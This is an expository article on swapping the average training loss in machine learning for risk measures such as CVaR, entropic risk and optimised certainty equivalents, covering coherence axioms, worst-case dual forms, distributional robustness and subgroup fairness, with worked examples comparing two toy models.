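# Replacing the Average Loss with a Risk Measure in Machine Learning: Risk Aversion, Robustness and Subgroup Fairness

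## What empirical risk minimisation optimises and what the average hides

Most machine-learning models learn by minimising their average error over the training examples. The average is the simplest case of a risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of errors into one number. Other risk measures give extra weight to the worst errors. Banks and engineers have used such measures for about 25 years, and machine-learning researchers have adopted them to avoid rare but very bad outcomes, to keep a model reliable when its data change after training, and to stop small groups of people from bearing most of the mistakes.

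### What the average measures

The basic quantity is the loss, a number for how badly a model did on one example; lower is better. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss might be the squared gap between the predicted price and the sale price. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, it might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write $\ell(h;Z)$ for the loss of model $h$ on example $Z$. Since $Z$ is a random draw from some distribution $\mu$ of possible cases, the loss is random too, and the loss distribution describes which losses a model incurs and how often. The population risk is the mean of that distribution:

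$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu}\big[\ell(h;Z)\big]$$

"Risk" here means expected loss and nothing more. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, trace the usage to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 onwards treated statistical inference as a matter of making decisions with costs attached. Nobody knows $\mu$, so nobody can compute $R$. What people do have is $n$ training examples, and the mean loss on those is the empirical risk:

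$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h;Z_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses, from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models, the one with the smallest empirical risk:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\hat R(h)$$

The mean became the default for several reasons, most of them good. One is that a short argument bounds how much worse ERM can be than the best candidate model, the one with the lowest population risk. Suppose that the training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and that every candidate's empirical risk is within $\varepsilon$ of its population risk. The ERM model's population risk is then at most $\varepsilon$ above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than the best candidate's, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above that candidate's population risk. So the ERM model's population risk is at most $2\varepsilon$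 above the best candidate's. Much of learning theory is about how many examples are needed to make $\varepsilon$ small.

That theory also developed around a loss for which the mean leaves out very little. The perceptron, a simple classifier from the late 1950s, and the 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that founded much of the field both concerned answers that are either right or wrong. As Holland and Tanabe point out, the mean of a loss that can only be 0 or 1 determines its whole distribution. An error rate of 3% doesn't show who is affected by the errors, but every error counts as the same size. Vapnik's later "general setting" extended the framework to losses of any size, where two models can have the same mean loss but very different distributions of loss.

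Using the average also makes training easy. Most models are trained by gradient steps, small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a few examples drawn at random give an unbiased estimate of it, however large the dataset. This doesn't hold for an objective that depends only on the worst losses, because an example's weight then depends on how its loss ranks against all the others.

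The average has another advantage for models that output probabilities. Under log-loss (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened), a model gets the lowest average by reporting the true probabilities. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) show in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that emphasising the tail changes this. If the true chances are 80% and 20%, and only the part of each loss above one half counts, the best forecast is roughly 61% and 39%. This forecast gives the unlikely outcome more than its true probability because the loss would otherwise be large when that outcome happens. A cautious user may want this, but the forecast is no longer accurate.

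### Ten losses, two models

Suppose someone tests two models on the same ten examples. Model A has a loss of 1 on nine of them and 11 on the tenth. Model B has a loss of 2.2 on all ten. The means are 2.0 and 2.2, so ERM selects A.

Often that is the right choice. Suppose the model handles 10,000 independent cases with this pattern of losses, and each loss is a cost to a firm that cares only about the total. Each of A's losses has a standard deviation of 3, so A's total is about 20,000, give or take 300, against 22,000 for B. A is almost certain to be cheaper. The mean is the correct quantity here because losses add up and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Among the coherent risk measures, a family that satisfies a few common-sense axioms, only the expected value has this additive property, as *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) notes. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive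 Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, sets two conditions for relying on the expectation. The decision should recur, with little concern about fluctuations along the way, and the decision-maker should be confident that the assumed probabilities give the correct mean.

With a single case instead of 10,000, A carries a one-in-ten chance of a loss five times as large as B's. Two standard quantities describe this bad end of a distribution. Both depend on a tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes under consideration. The quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

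$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{u : P(L\le u)\ge 1-\alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst $\alpha$ fraction of losses, or equivalently the average of all the quantiles further out than $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst loss. On a sample of $n$ losses with $\alpha=k/n$, it is the average of the $k$ largest. Other names for it are expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile. Many writers label it by $1-\alpha$, so a "95% CVaR" has $\alpha=0.05$.

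| Score | Model A | Model B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 | A |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 6 | 2.2 | B |
| Worst loss | 11 | 2.2 | B |

At $\alpha=0.2$ only the two worst examples count. A's two largest losses are 11 and 1, which average 6, while B's average stays at 2.2, so the choice switches from A to B. A much milder setting is enough to cause the switch. A's worst nine losses average 2.11, still below B's 2.2, but its worst eight average 2.25.

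The quantile, by contrast, still favours A, and would do so even if the tenth loss were 11,000, because VaR depends on how often losses exceed a level, not by how much. Royset makes the same objection to VaR in general.

When losses tie at the quantile, CVaR may include only some of them. For A, CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ averages the loss of 11 and exactly one of the nine losses tied at 1, which gives 6. Averaging every loss at or above the quantile of 1 would include all ten examples and give 2.0, and averaging only the losses strictly above it would give 11. Royset reports that this discrepancy sometimes causes confusion and advises explaining CVaR to practitioners as the average of the worst outcomes and leaving the splitting of ties to the formula.

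### Why leave the average

A single bad outcome can be ruinous. Royset gives earthquakes, Mars landings and certain military missions as situations that arise only once or a few times, where an average over hypothetical repetitions is little comfort. Driverless cars make decisions constantly, but a crash is not acceptable just because the other journeys went well. Löhr and colleagues give the example of a treatment policy that works well on average but may still give one patient catastrophic care.

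ERM's guarantee depends on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training data, but the mix of cases may change after training. Suppose the tenth example represents a type of case that makes up 10% of the training data. If its share rises to 12% in use, A's mean loss reaches 2.2 and A loses its advantage over B. At 20%, A's mean loss is 3.0. B's mean loss stays the same because B does equally well on every case. Guarding against bad outcomes and guarding against a change in the mix of cases therefore seem related, and for CVaR they are the same calculation.

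A small group may carry the high losses. The average weights each group by its share of the data, so a group that makes up 1% of the examples can suffer losses 50 points higher at a cost of only half a point in the mean. The direct way to expose this is the worst-group risk, the average loss of the group that fares worst:

$$\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h;Z)\mid Z\in g\big]$$

If A's nine easy examples come from a majority and the tenth from a minority, A's worst-group risk is 11 and B's is 2.2. Leaving ethnicity, gender or income out of the dataset does not protect under-represented groups. Holland and Tanabe list poor results for these groups, even in data without such attributes, among the main failures of average-case training.

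### The tail of what?

CVaR is a function of a random variable, and papers in this area apply it to different ones. The variable may be the loss on one example, the average loss of a group, or the return of a policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions step by step, and its return is the total reward it collects in one run, so the bad tail is the low one. Much confusion comes from authors not specifying the variable, because the same risk measure at the same $\alpha$ can favour different models depending on which variable is used.

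The same 10,000 independent cases can also be treated as one run of a policy. The worst fifth of A's runs have an average total loss of about 20,420, while every run of B has a total loss of 22,000. So CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ favours B when the random variable is a single loss and A when it is the total loss of a run. This happens because independent bad losses average out within a run. A run in which one mistake leads to the next would be much worse.

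Comparing groups can reverse the ranking of models in the same way. Split the ten examples into two groups of five, and let a Model C have a loss of 6 on one example in each group and 1 on the rest. Its mean loss is 2.0 in both groups, so its worst-group risk is lower than B's 2.2, but its CVaR over examples at $\alpha=0.2$ is 6. Someone worried about unequal treatment of groups could reasonably prefer C, but someone worried about bad individual outcomes would not. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) treats the groups' losses jointly as a random vector, partly because one-variable risk measures do not add up across the parts of a system.

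### How risk measures reached machine learning

In the 1990s VaR was the principal tool for measuring financial risk. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure should have and called measures with all four "coherent". Quantile-based methods such as VaR lack one of these properties, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of a combined position never exceed the sum of the separate risks. Heath, who co-wrote the paper, objected in the abstract of a talk with the same title that using VaR can discourage diversification.

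In an example from Royset's survey, two independent investments each lose two dollars per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and otherwise earn one dollar. An investor who puts a million dollars into one of them has a VaR of minus one million (a gain) at $\alpha=0.1$, because the bad outcome has a probability of exactly 0.1 and falls just outside the quantile. Splitting the money evenly cuts the chance of losing two million from 10% to 1%, yet VaR worsens to a loss of half a million, while CVaR improves from a loss of two million to one of 0.65 million.

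CVaR caught on largely because Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found an easy way to minimise it. They proved that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{v}\Big\{v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,L-v)\big]\Big\}$$

For Model A at $\alpha=0.2$, $v=0$ gives 10, $v=2$ gives 6.5 and $v=1$ gives 6, which is the correct value. The best $v$ is the quantile itself. Searching over the model and $v$ together minimises CVaR and also finds the quantile, so it doesn't have to be known in advance. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the joint problem is convex too. The proof assumed continuous losses, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete losses, which any finite dataset produces. The 1999 paper already proposed using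 the method outside finance.

Machine learning researchers had by then arrived at the same objective without recognising it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. In 2000 Schölkopf and colleagues introduced a version with a parameter $\nu$ that caps the fraction of training examples falling inside the margin or on the wrong side. Gotoh and Takeda (2004), in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, built a classifier from CVaR and proved it equivalent to the $\nu$ version under some parameter settings. Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, showed that the extended $\nu$ machine, a 2003 variant that lets $\nu$ range over all fractions, minimises exactly the CVaR of the margin error, with $\nu$ in the role of $\alpha$. The margin error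 is an example's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the wrong side. The original "hard-margin" machine minimises the single worst margin error, so a positive $\nu$ makes the classifier less sensitive to one outlier, though CVaR still puts more weight on the worst examples than the mean does. *Novelty detection on path space* (2025) describes a 2014 extension of the result to one-class machines, which learn what normal data look like and flag the rest.

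In *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, Holland and Tanabe organise the growing range of alternatives to the average loss. They treat the mean as one property of the loss distribution among many, alongside quantiles, variance and tail averages, and ask what makes a loss distribution desirable. They don't think there is a general answer. In their view, the choice of criterion for a given problem is often subjective, and methods for eliciting the preferences of the people concerned are still at an early stage.

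## Risk measures, and why each is a worst-case average

Some criteria behave so oddly that a trainer can discard them in advance, though Holland and Tanabe may be right that no single criterion suits every learning problem. Artzner and colleagues wrote their four axioms for bank capital, but all four also apply to a model's losses. Together, the axioms imply that a measure satisfying them is an ordinary average of the losses, taken over a pessimistic distribution of examples instead of the original one. Writing a measure in that form shows what it protects against and how far the protection goes.

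### The coherence axioms

Let $L$ stand for the losses that a model incurs, one on each example, and let $\rho(L)$ be the number that a risk measure assigns to them. A coherent risk measure has four properties, which hold for all losses $L$ and $L'$, every constant $c$ and every scale $s\ge 0$:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | $\rho(L)\le\rho(L')$ whenever $L\le L'$ on every example |
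| Translation | $\rho(L+c)=\rho(L)+c$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(sL)=s\,\rho(L)$ |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(L+L')\le\rho(L)+\rho(L')$ |

Monotonicity means that a model that does at least as well as another on every example never gets a worse score. If a risk measure lacks this property, training can raise the loss on one example without lowering it on any other. One of the most natural replacements for the mean is not monotone.

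The translation axiom prevents an irrelevant constant added to every loss from changing the choice of model. Such constants are common. For example, if a regression model assumes noise of variance one, its log-loss is half the squared error plus about 0.92. The average of the squared losses breaks the axiom. It is 13 for Model A of the previous section, which has nine losses of 1 and one of 11, and 4.84 for Model B, whose ten losses are all 2.2, so B has the lower score. If we add 21 to every loss of both models, the scores become 538 for A and 538.24 for B, so A now has the lower score.

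Because a coherent risk measure is positively homogeneous, it ranks models the same way whatever the units of the loss. For example, log-loss is measured in nats or bits, depending on the base of the logarithm, and converting from nats to bits multiplies every loss by about 1.44.

For a positively homogeneous risk measure, subadditivity is equivalent to convexity, which means that averaging two models' losses example by example gives a risk no higher than the average of their two risks. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and under squared error or log-loss its loss on any example is at most the average of its members' losses. Its risk under a coherent measure is therefore never higher than the average of its members' risks. This is not guaranteed for VaR, which in the previous section was higher when the investor split money between two independent investments.

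Convexity and monotonicity also affect whether training is tractable. Royset notes that a risk measure with both properties gives a convex training objective when each example's loss is convex in the model's parameters. A measure that is convex but not monotone guarantees this only when the losses are linear in the parameters.

Some useful measures lack one of the four properties. Researchers in finance soon studied convex risk measures, which need not be positively homogeneous, because a loss ten times as large may be more than ten times as bad.

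### The main replacements for the mean

CVaR satisfies all four axioms, and it is also the building block for many other measures. A spectral risk measure averages all the quantiles of the loss, with more weight on the worse ones:

$$\rho_\sigma(L)=\int_0^1\sigma(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

Here $u=0$ is the worst end of the distribution, and the weight $\sigma(u)$ is non-negative, never increases with $u$ and integrates to 1. A weight of $1/\alpha$ up to $u=\alpha$ and 0 beyond it gives CVaR. A weight with several steps gives a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions, and a smooth weight gives a mixture of infinitely many. A common choice is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. With equal weights and $\alpha=0.2$, Model A scores $\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac12\times6=4$. Model B scores 2.2 under this and every other measure in this section, because the risk of a constant loss is that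 constant.

Royset reviews a theorem of Kusuoka about coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the losses, not on which example has which loss. Under mild technical conditions, each of these measures equals the largest value over some set of weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions. So if one model has a lower CVaR than another at every tail fraction, it is also better under all of these measures, and the exact choice of measure matters much less. Royset suggests plotting CVaR against the tail fraction to check. For Model A the curve is $1+1/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1 and stays at 11 below that. It crosses B's flat line of 2.2 at $\alpha=5/6$. Neither model is better at every tail fraction, so the choice between them depends on how cautious the user is.

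A statistician's first idea might be to add a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\rho(L)=\mathbb{E}[L]+\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(L)$$

Model A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, so at $\lambda=1$ it scores 5. But the standard deviation treats unusually low losses the same way as unusually high ones. A model with a loss of 10 on nine examples and 0 on the tenth has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so it scores 12. A model with a loss of 10 on all ten examples scores 10. The second model gets the better score even though its loss is higher on one example and equal on the rest, which violates monotonicity.

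This can misdirect training. Suppose one example has a constant loss of 10 and another has loss $x^2$, where $x$ is the model's only parameter. The sensible answer is $x=0$. For $x^2\le10$ the mean is $5+x^2/2$ and the standard deviation is $5-x^2/2$, so at $\lambda=2$ the objective is $15-x^2/2$, which is largest at $x=0$. Gradient descent from any other point in this range moves $x$ away from 0 until $x^2=10$, where both losses are 10.

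Counting only the deviations above the mean repairs the fault. The mean plus upper semideviation is

$$\rho(L)=\mathbb{E}[L]+\lambda\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,L-\mathbb{E}[L])^2\big]}$$

and it is monotone for $\lambda$ up to 1. At $\lambda=1$ the model with nine losses of 10 and one of 0 scores 9.95, just below 10, and Model A scores 4.85.

Entropic risk penalises high losses exponentially:

$$\rho_t(L)=\frac{1}{t}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big]$$

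*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) studied the version computed on training examples as a general substitute for the average loss. It also allowed negative $t$, which gives high losses less weight and so suits data with corrupted examples. The measure approaches the mean as $t$ approaches 0 and the largest loss as $t$ grows. For small $t$ it is roughly the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance.

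Model A's entropic risk moves quickly between those limits. It is 2.05 at $t=0.01$, equals Model B's at about $t=0.04$, and reaches 2.59 at $t=0.1$. At $t=1$ it is $\log(0.9e+0.1e^{11})\approx8.70$, whereas the variance approximation gives 6.5. Almost all of the 8.70 comes from the one example with loss 11, since $11-\log 10$ is also 8.70 to two decimal places. The right value of $t$ depends on the scale of the loss, because entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. For log-loss, $t=1$ in nats corresponds to $t=0.69$ in bits. Someone who copies a value of $t$ from another project without checking the units may get a much more or much less cautious model than intended.

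### Optimised certainty equivalents

CVaR, entropic risk and the mean plus a multiple of the variance look quite different, but all three come from one formula, which the operations researchers Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced in 1986. An optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) is

$$\rho_\psi(L)=\inf_m\Big\{m+\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(L-m)\big]\Big\}$$

where $\psi$ is a convex penalty function with $\psi(0)=0$ and $\psi(x)\ge x$. The usual reading is financial. Someone who faces an uncertain loss sets aside an amount $m$ now, and later suffers the penalty $\psi$ on whatever part of the loss $m$ fails to cover. The OCE is the lowest total cost.

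| Penalty $\psi(x)$ | Resulting measure |
|---|---|
| $x$ | Mean |
| $\max(0,x)/\alpha$ | CVaR at tail fraction $\alpha$ |
| $(e^{tx}-1)/t$ | Entropic risk |
| $x+\kappa x^2$ | Mean plus $\kappa$ times the variance |

For the entropic risk, setting the derivative in $m$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{t(L-m)}]=1$, so $m=\tfrac1t\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tL}]$. The expected penalty is zero at this $m$, so the entropic risk equals the best amount to set aside.

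The formula is convenient because the objective is an expectation once $m$ is fixed. Each example contributes a separate term, and a trainer can minimise over the model and $m$ together. Until recently, no set of principles singled out this class. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) supplies three. Normalisation sets the risk of a loss that is certain equal to its amount. Strong risk aversion means that spreading a loss out around the same mean never lowers its risk. The new axiom, fair-coin compensation, concerns two institutions that must take on two losses, $X$ and $Y$, and toss a coin to decide who gets which. Before the toss, they may agree that whoever receives $X$ will pay an amount $a$ to whoever receives $Y$. The axiom requires that the best choice of $a$ remove all the extra risk that the toss creates, so that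 each institution's risk equals the average of $\rho(X)$ and $\rho(Y)$.

Every OCE has this property because of its single threshold $m$. Before the toss, an institution faces $X+a$ or $Y-a$ with equal probability and must pick one $m$ for both. This amounts to using a threshold of $m-a$ for $X$ and $m+a$ for $Y$. Since $m$ and $a$ are both free, the two thresholds can be chosen independently, each at its best value. The converse, that only OCEs satisfy all three axioms, is the harder half of the theorem.

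An average of two CVaRs is therefore outside the class, even though it is coherent. In the paper's example, $X$ is always 0 and $Y$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A payment of 0.5 removes the extra risk for CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, but CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ requires a payment of 1. No single payment works for both, and under the average of the two measures, any payment leaves a combined excess of at least 1/6. VaR also violates the axiom.

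Further axioms narrow the class. Monotonicity leaves the OCEs whose penalty never decreases, which excludes the mean plus variance. Adding positive homogeneity leaves only mixtures of the mean with a single CVaR. If the measure must instead rank two losses the same way after a coin toss mixes each of them with a common third loss, only entropic risk and the mean remain. The mean is therefore the only monotone OCE that is both positively homogeneous and consistent under such mixing, so any risk-averse one lacks at least one of these properties. Blier-Wong and colleagues propose fair-coin compensation as a principle for financial regulators, and their argument does not apply directly to training, where nobody makes side payments. The boundary of the class still applies: an objective with one threshold is an OCE, while a spectral measure with several steps is not, because it needs several thresholds.

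### Deriving the worst case from the axioms

The claim that every coherent measure is a worst-case average follows from the axioms in a few steps. Take a finite set of examples with original probabilities $p_i$, and fix one list of losses $L^0$. Since $\rho$ is convex, its graph has a supporting plane at $L^0$. That is, there are slopes $q_i$ such that, for every other list of losses $L$,

$$\rho(L)\ge\rho(L^0)+\sum_i q_i\,(L_i-L^0_i)$$

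Setting $L=0$ makes the left side 0 by positive homogeneity, so $\rho(L^0)\le\sum_i q_iL^0_i$. Setting $L=2L^0$ makes the left side $2\rho(L^0)$, so $\rho(L^0)\ge\sum_i q_iL^0_i$. Therefore $\rho(L^0)=\sum_i q_iL^0_i$, and the inequality simplifies to $\rho(L)\ge\sum_i q_iL_i$ for every $L$.

With $L=L^0+c$, translation gives $c\ge c\sum_i q_i$. This holds for both positive and negative $c$, so the slopes sum to 1. If the loss on a single example $i$ falls by 1, then by monotonicity the left side is at most $\rho(L^0)$. The right side is $\rho(L^0)-q_i$, so $q_i$ cannot be negative.

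The slopes are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the examples. Repeating the argument at every $L^0$ and collecting the distributions in a set $\mathcal{Q}$ gives the dual form:

$$\rho(L)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\sum_i q_iL_i$$

Royset derives the same result for general random losses, with an extra continuity condition. Conversely, any worst-case average satisfies all four axioms, because an expected loss satisfies them and taking the largest over a set of distributions preserves them. Subadditivity, for instance, holds because the worst distribution for a sum of two losses need not be the worst for either one.

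We can write $q_i=p_iw_i$, where the weight $w_i$ is the factor by which an example's probability changes. The weights average 1 under the original distribution. If we drop the monotonicity axiom, some weights in the dual form may be negative. Without positive homogeneity, the dual form maximizes the expected loss under $q$ minus a penalty that depends on $q$.

Mean plus standard deviation is not monotone, so its weights can be negative. At $\lambda=1$ they are $w_i=1+(L_i-\mathbb{E}[L])/\mathrm{sd}(L)$. For the model with nine losses of 10 and one of 0, the weight is 4/3 on each of the nine and $-2$ on the tenth. The weighted average is $0.1\times(9\times\tfrac43\times10)=12$, as before. Because the tenth weight is negative, a small increase in the tenth loss lowers the score.

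Worst-group risk also has the dual form. Its set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains one distribution per group, which divides all the probability among that group's examples. Worst-group risk is coherent, but Kusuoka's theorem does not apply to it, because it depends on which examples have the losses as well as on how large the losses are.

### CVaR caps every weight, and the threshold formula follows

For CVaR, the set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution in which no example has more than $1/\alpha$ times its original probability:

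$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_q\Big\{\sum_i q_iL_i \;:\; 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i=1\Big\}$$

The maximum comes from giving the worst example as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This averages the worst $\alpha$ fraction of the losses. For Model A at $\alpha=0.2$, the cap is five times the original probability. The probability of the loss of 11 rises from 10% to 50%, the losses of 1 share the other 50%, and the expected loss is $0.5\times11+0.5\times1=6$.

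Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, which the previous section stated without proof, follows from this cap. Take any threshold $v$ and any weights $w$ between 0 and $1/\alpha$ that average 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[wL]=v+\mathbb{E}[w(L-v)]\le v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,L-v)\big]$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because replacing negative values of $L-v$ by 0 cannot lower the average, and once all the terms are non-negative, raising every weight to its cap cannot lower it either. So each threshold gives an upper bound on every reweighted loss, including the worst one.

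The bound is exact for the right choice of $v$ and $w$. Let $v$ be the quantile, and let $w$ be $1/\alpha$ for losses above it and 0 for losses below it, with the remaining weight on losses equal to it so that the weights average 1. Every inequality in the derivation then holds with equality, so the smallest upper bound over all thresholds equals the largest reweighted loss, as the formula states. For Model A, where the quantile is 1, the weights are 5 on the tenth example and 5/9 on each of the nine ties.

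The worst-case weights also determine the training step. Royset shows that weighting the gradients of the individual losses by them gives a gradient of the risk measure (strictly, a subgradient, since CVaR has kinks). For Model A, the tenth example's gradient would get nine times the weight of any other.

### Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets

Capping each weight is only one way to limit how far the pessimistic distribution may stray. Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, describe a broader family that measures the distance from $p$ to $q$ with a convex function $f$ for which $f(1)=0$:

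$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i p_i\,f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The risk is the largest expected loss over all $q$ with $D_f(q\,\|\,p)$ at most some radius. CVaR is the case where $f$ is 0 up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. If $f(y)=y\log y$, then $D_f$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of $q_i/p_i$ under $q$.

Entropic risk uses the KL divergence as a penalty instead of a limit:

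$$\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{tL}\big]=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[L]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To prove it, let $q^*$ be the distribution with probabilities proportional to $p_ie^{tL_i}$. Expanding the definition of the divergence gives, for any $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac1t\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{tL}\big]-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, so $q^*$ is the worst case. Li and colleagues show that training uses the same weights, because the gradient of the tilted loss is the average of the examples' gradients, weighted in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$. At $t=1$ the tenth example of Model A gets about 22,000 times as much weight as each of the others, which raises its share of the probability to 99.96%. The expected loss under $q^*$ is then nearly 11, and subtracting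 the penalty of 2.30 leaves 8.70.

Using a fixed radius instead of a penalty restores positive homogeneity. With a KL radius of $\log(1/\alpha)$, the result is entropic value at risk (EVaR). EVaR is at least as large as CVaR at the same $\alpha$, because if no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, the average of their logarithms cannot exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$, so every distribution that CVaR allows is also inside the KL ball. Agrawal and colleagues add an even more cautious measure, which limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The same $\alpha$ can mean very different amounts of caution under these measures. For Model A at $\alpha=0.2$, VaR is 1, CVaR is 6, EVaR is about 9.65 and the measure from Agrawal and colleagues is about 10.97.

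The chi-square divergence uses $f(y)=(y-1)^2$, so it is the variance of the weights. (Some authors halve it, which halves the radius too.) Suppose the radius is $r$. Since the weights average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[wL]=\mathbb{E}[L]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)(L-\mathbb{E}[L])\big]\le\mathbb{E}[L]+\sqrt{r}\;\mathrm{sd}(L)$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when $w=1+\sqrt r\,(L-\mathbb{E}[L])/\mathrm{sd}(L)$. At $r=1$, Model A's weights are 2/3 on the nine easy examples and 4 on the tenth. Their variance is $0.9\times\tfrac19+0.1\times9=1$, exactly the radius, and the weighted loss is $0.6+4.4=5$. This is the same 5 that the mean plus one standard deviation gave.

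The two measures differ only when the formula would make some weight negative, which happens if a loss lies more than $\mathrm{sd}(L)/\sqrt r$ below the mean. The chi-square ball contains only probability distributions, so its weights cannot go below zero. For the model with nine losses of 10 and one of 0, the worst distribution gives the easy example zero weight, and the risk is 10 instead of 12. The chi-square measure is therefore a monotone version of mean plus standard deviation.

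If the tenth type of case has probability $s$, Model A's expected loss is $1+10s$. The table gives $s$ in each measure's worst-case distribution.

| Measure | Share of the tenth example | Score of Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 2 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | 30% | 4 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 1 | 40% | 5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 50% | 6 |
| KL ball, radius log 5 | 86% | 9.65 |
| Entropic risk, t = 1 | 99.96% | 8.70 after the penalty |
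| Largest loss | 100% | 11 |

### Risk aversion and robustness are one calculation

Royset illustrates the dual form with two imaginary decision-makers. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he compares models by CVaR. Ms. Ambiguous cares only about the expected loss but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes the expected loss under the worst distribution she can get by multiplying each probability by a factor between 0 and $1/\alpha$. They give every model the same score and therefore choose the same one. For Model A at $\alpha=0.2$, he averages the worst fifth of the losses, she computes the expected loss with the hard type of case raised from 10% to 50% of the total, and both get 6.

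Ms. Ambiguous is doing distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set. Every coherent risk measure defines such a problem, with $\mathcal{Q}$ as the uncertainty set, and every set of reweighted distributions defines a coherent risk measure. Someone who uses CVaR to guard against rare bad outcomes is therefore also protected against certain changes in the data distribution. One such change is putting all the probability on a group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, because this multiplies each member's share by at most $1/\alpha$. Fairness guarantees for unknown groups rely on this fact.

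The equivalence leaves open how large the uncertainty set should be. Someone averse to risk would set $\alpha$ by deciding how much average performance to give up for milder worst outcomes. Someone worried about a change in the data would ask how much the mix of cases might plausibly shift, and could well arrive at a different value. At $\alpha=0.2$, Model A's score allows for a fivefold rise in the hard cases. Model A has the better average until their share reaches 12%, so if nobody expects the share to go higher than that, ranking the models by CVaR overstates the danger.

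The two motives also differ in whether data can test them. After deployment, we can check whether the data have changed by counting how often each type of case occurs, but an aversion to bad outcomes is a preference, which data cannot show to be mistaken.

### Cases outside the training distribution

All the sets so far only reweight the original distribution, so a case with zero probability under the original also has zero probability under every distribution in the set. Royset makes this an explicit condition for converting a DRO problem into a risk measure. With a finite training sample, only the training examples can receive weight, so no choice of $\alpha$, $t$ or radius can give Model A a score above 11. If a new type of case with a loss of 50 appears once the model is in use, none of these measures will have taken it into account.

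Protection can fail even when every possible outcome is in the data. Löhr and colleagues point out that CVaR builds its set around an estimated distribution. If the estimate is poor, the true distribution may lie outside the set, where the worst case offers no protection. They instead consider all the distributions that the data near a given input make plausible, which form a KL ball that shrinks as the number of similar training cases grows. They also measure the divergence in the opposite order, from the estimate to the candidate, which keeps it finite even when a candidate gives some probability to an outcome that the estimate rules out.

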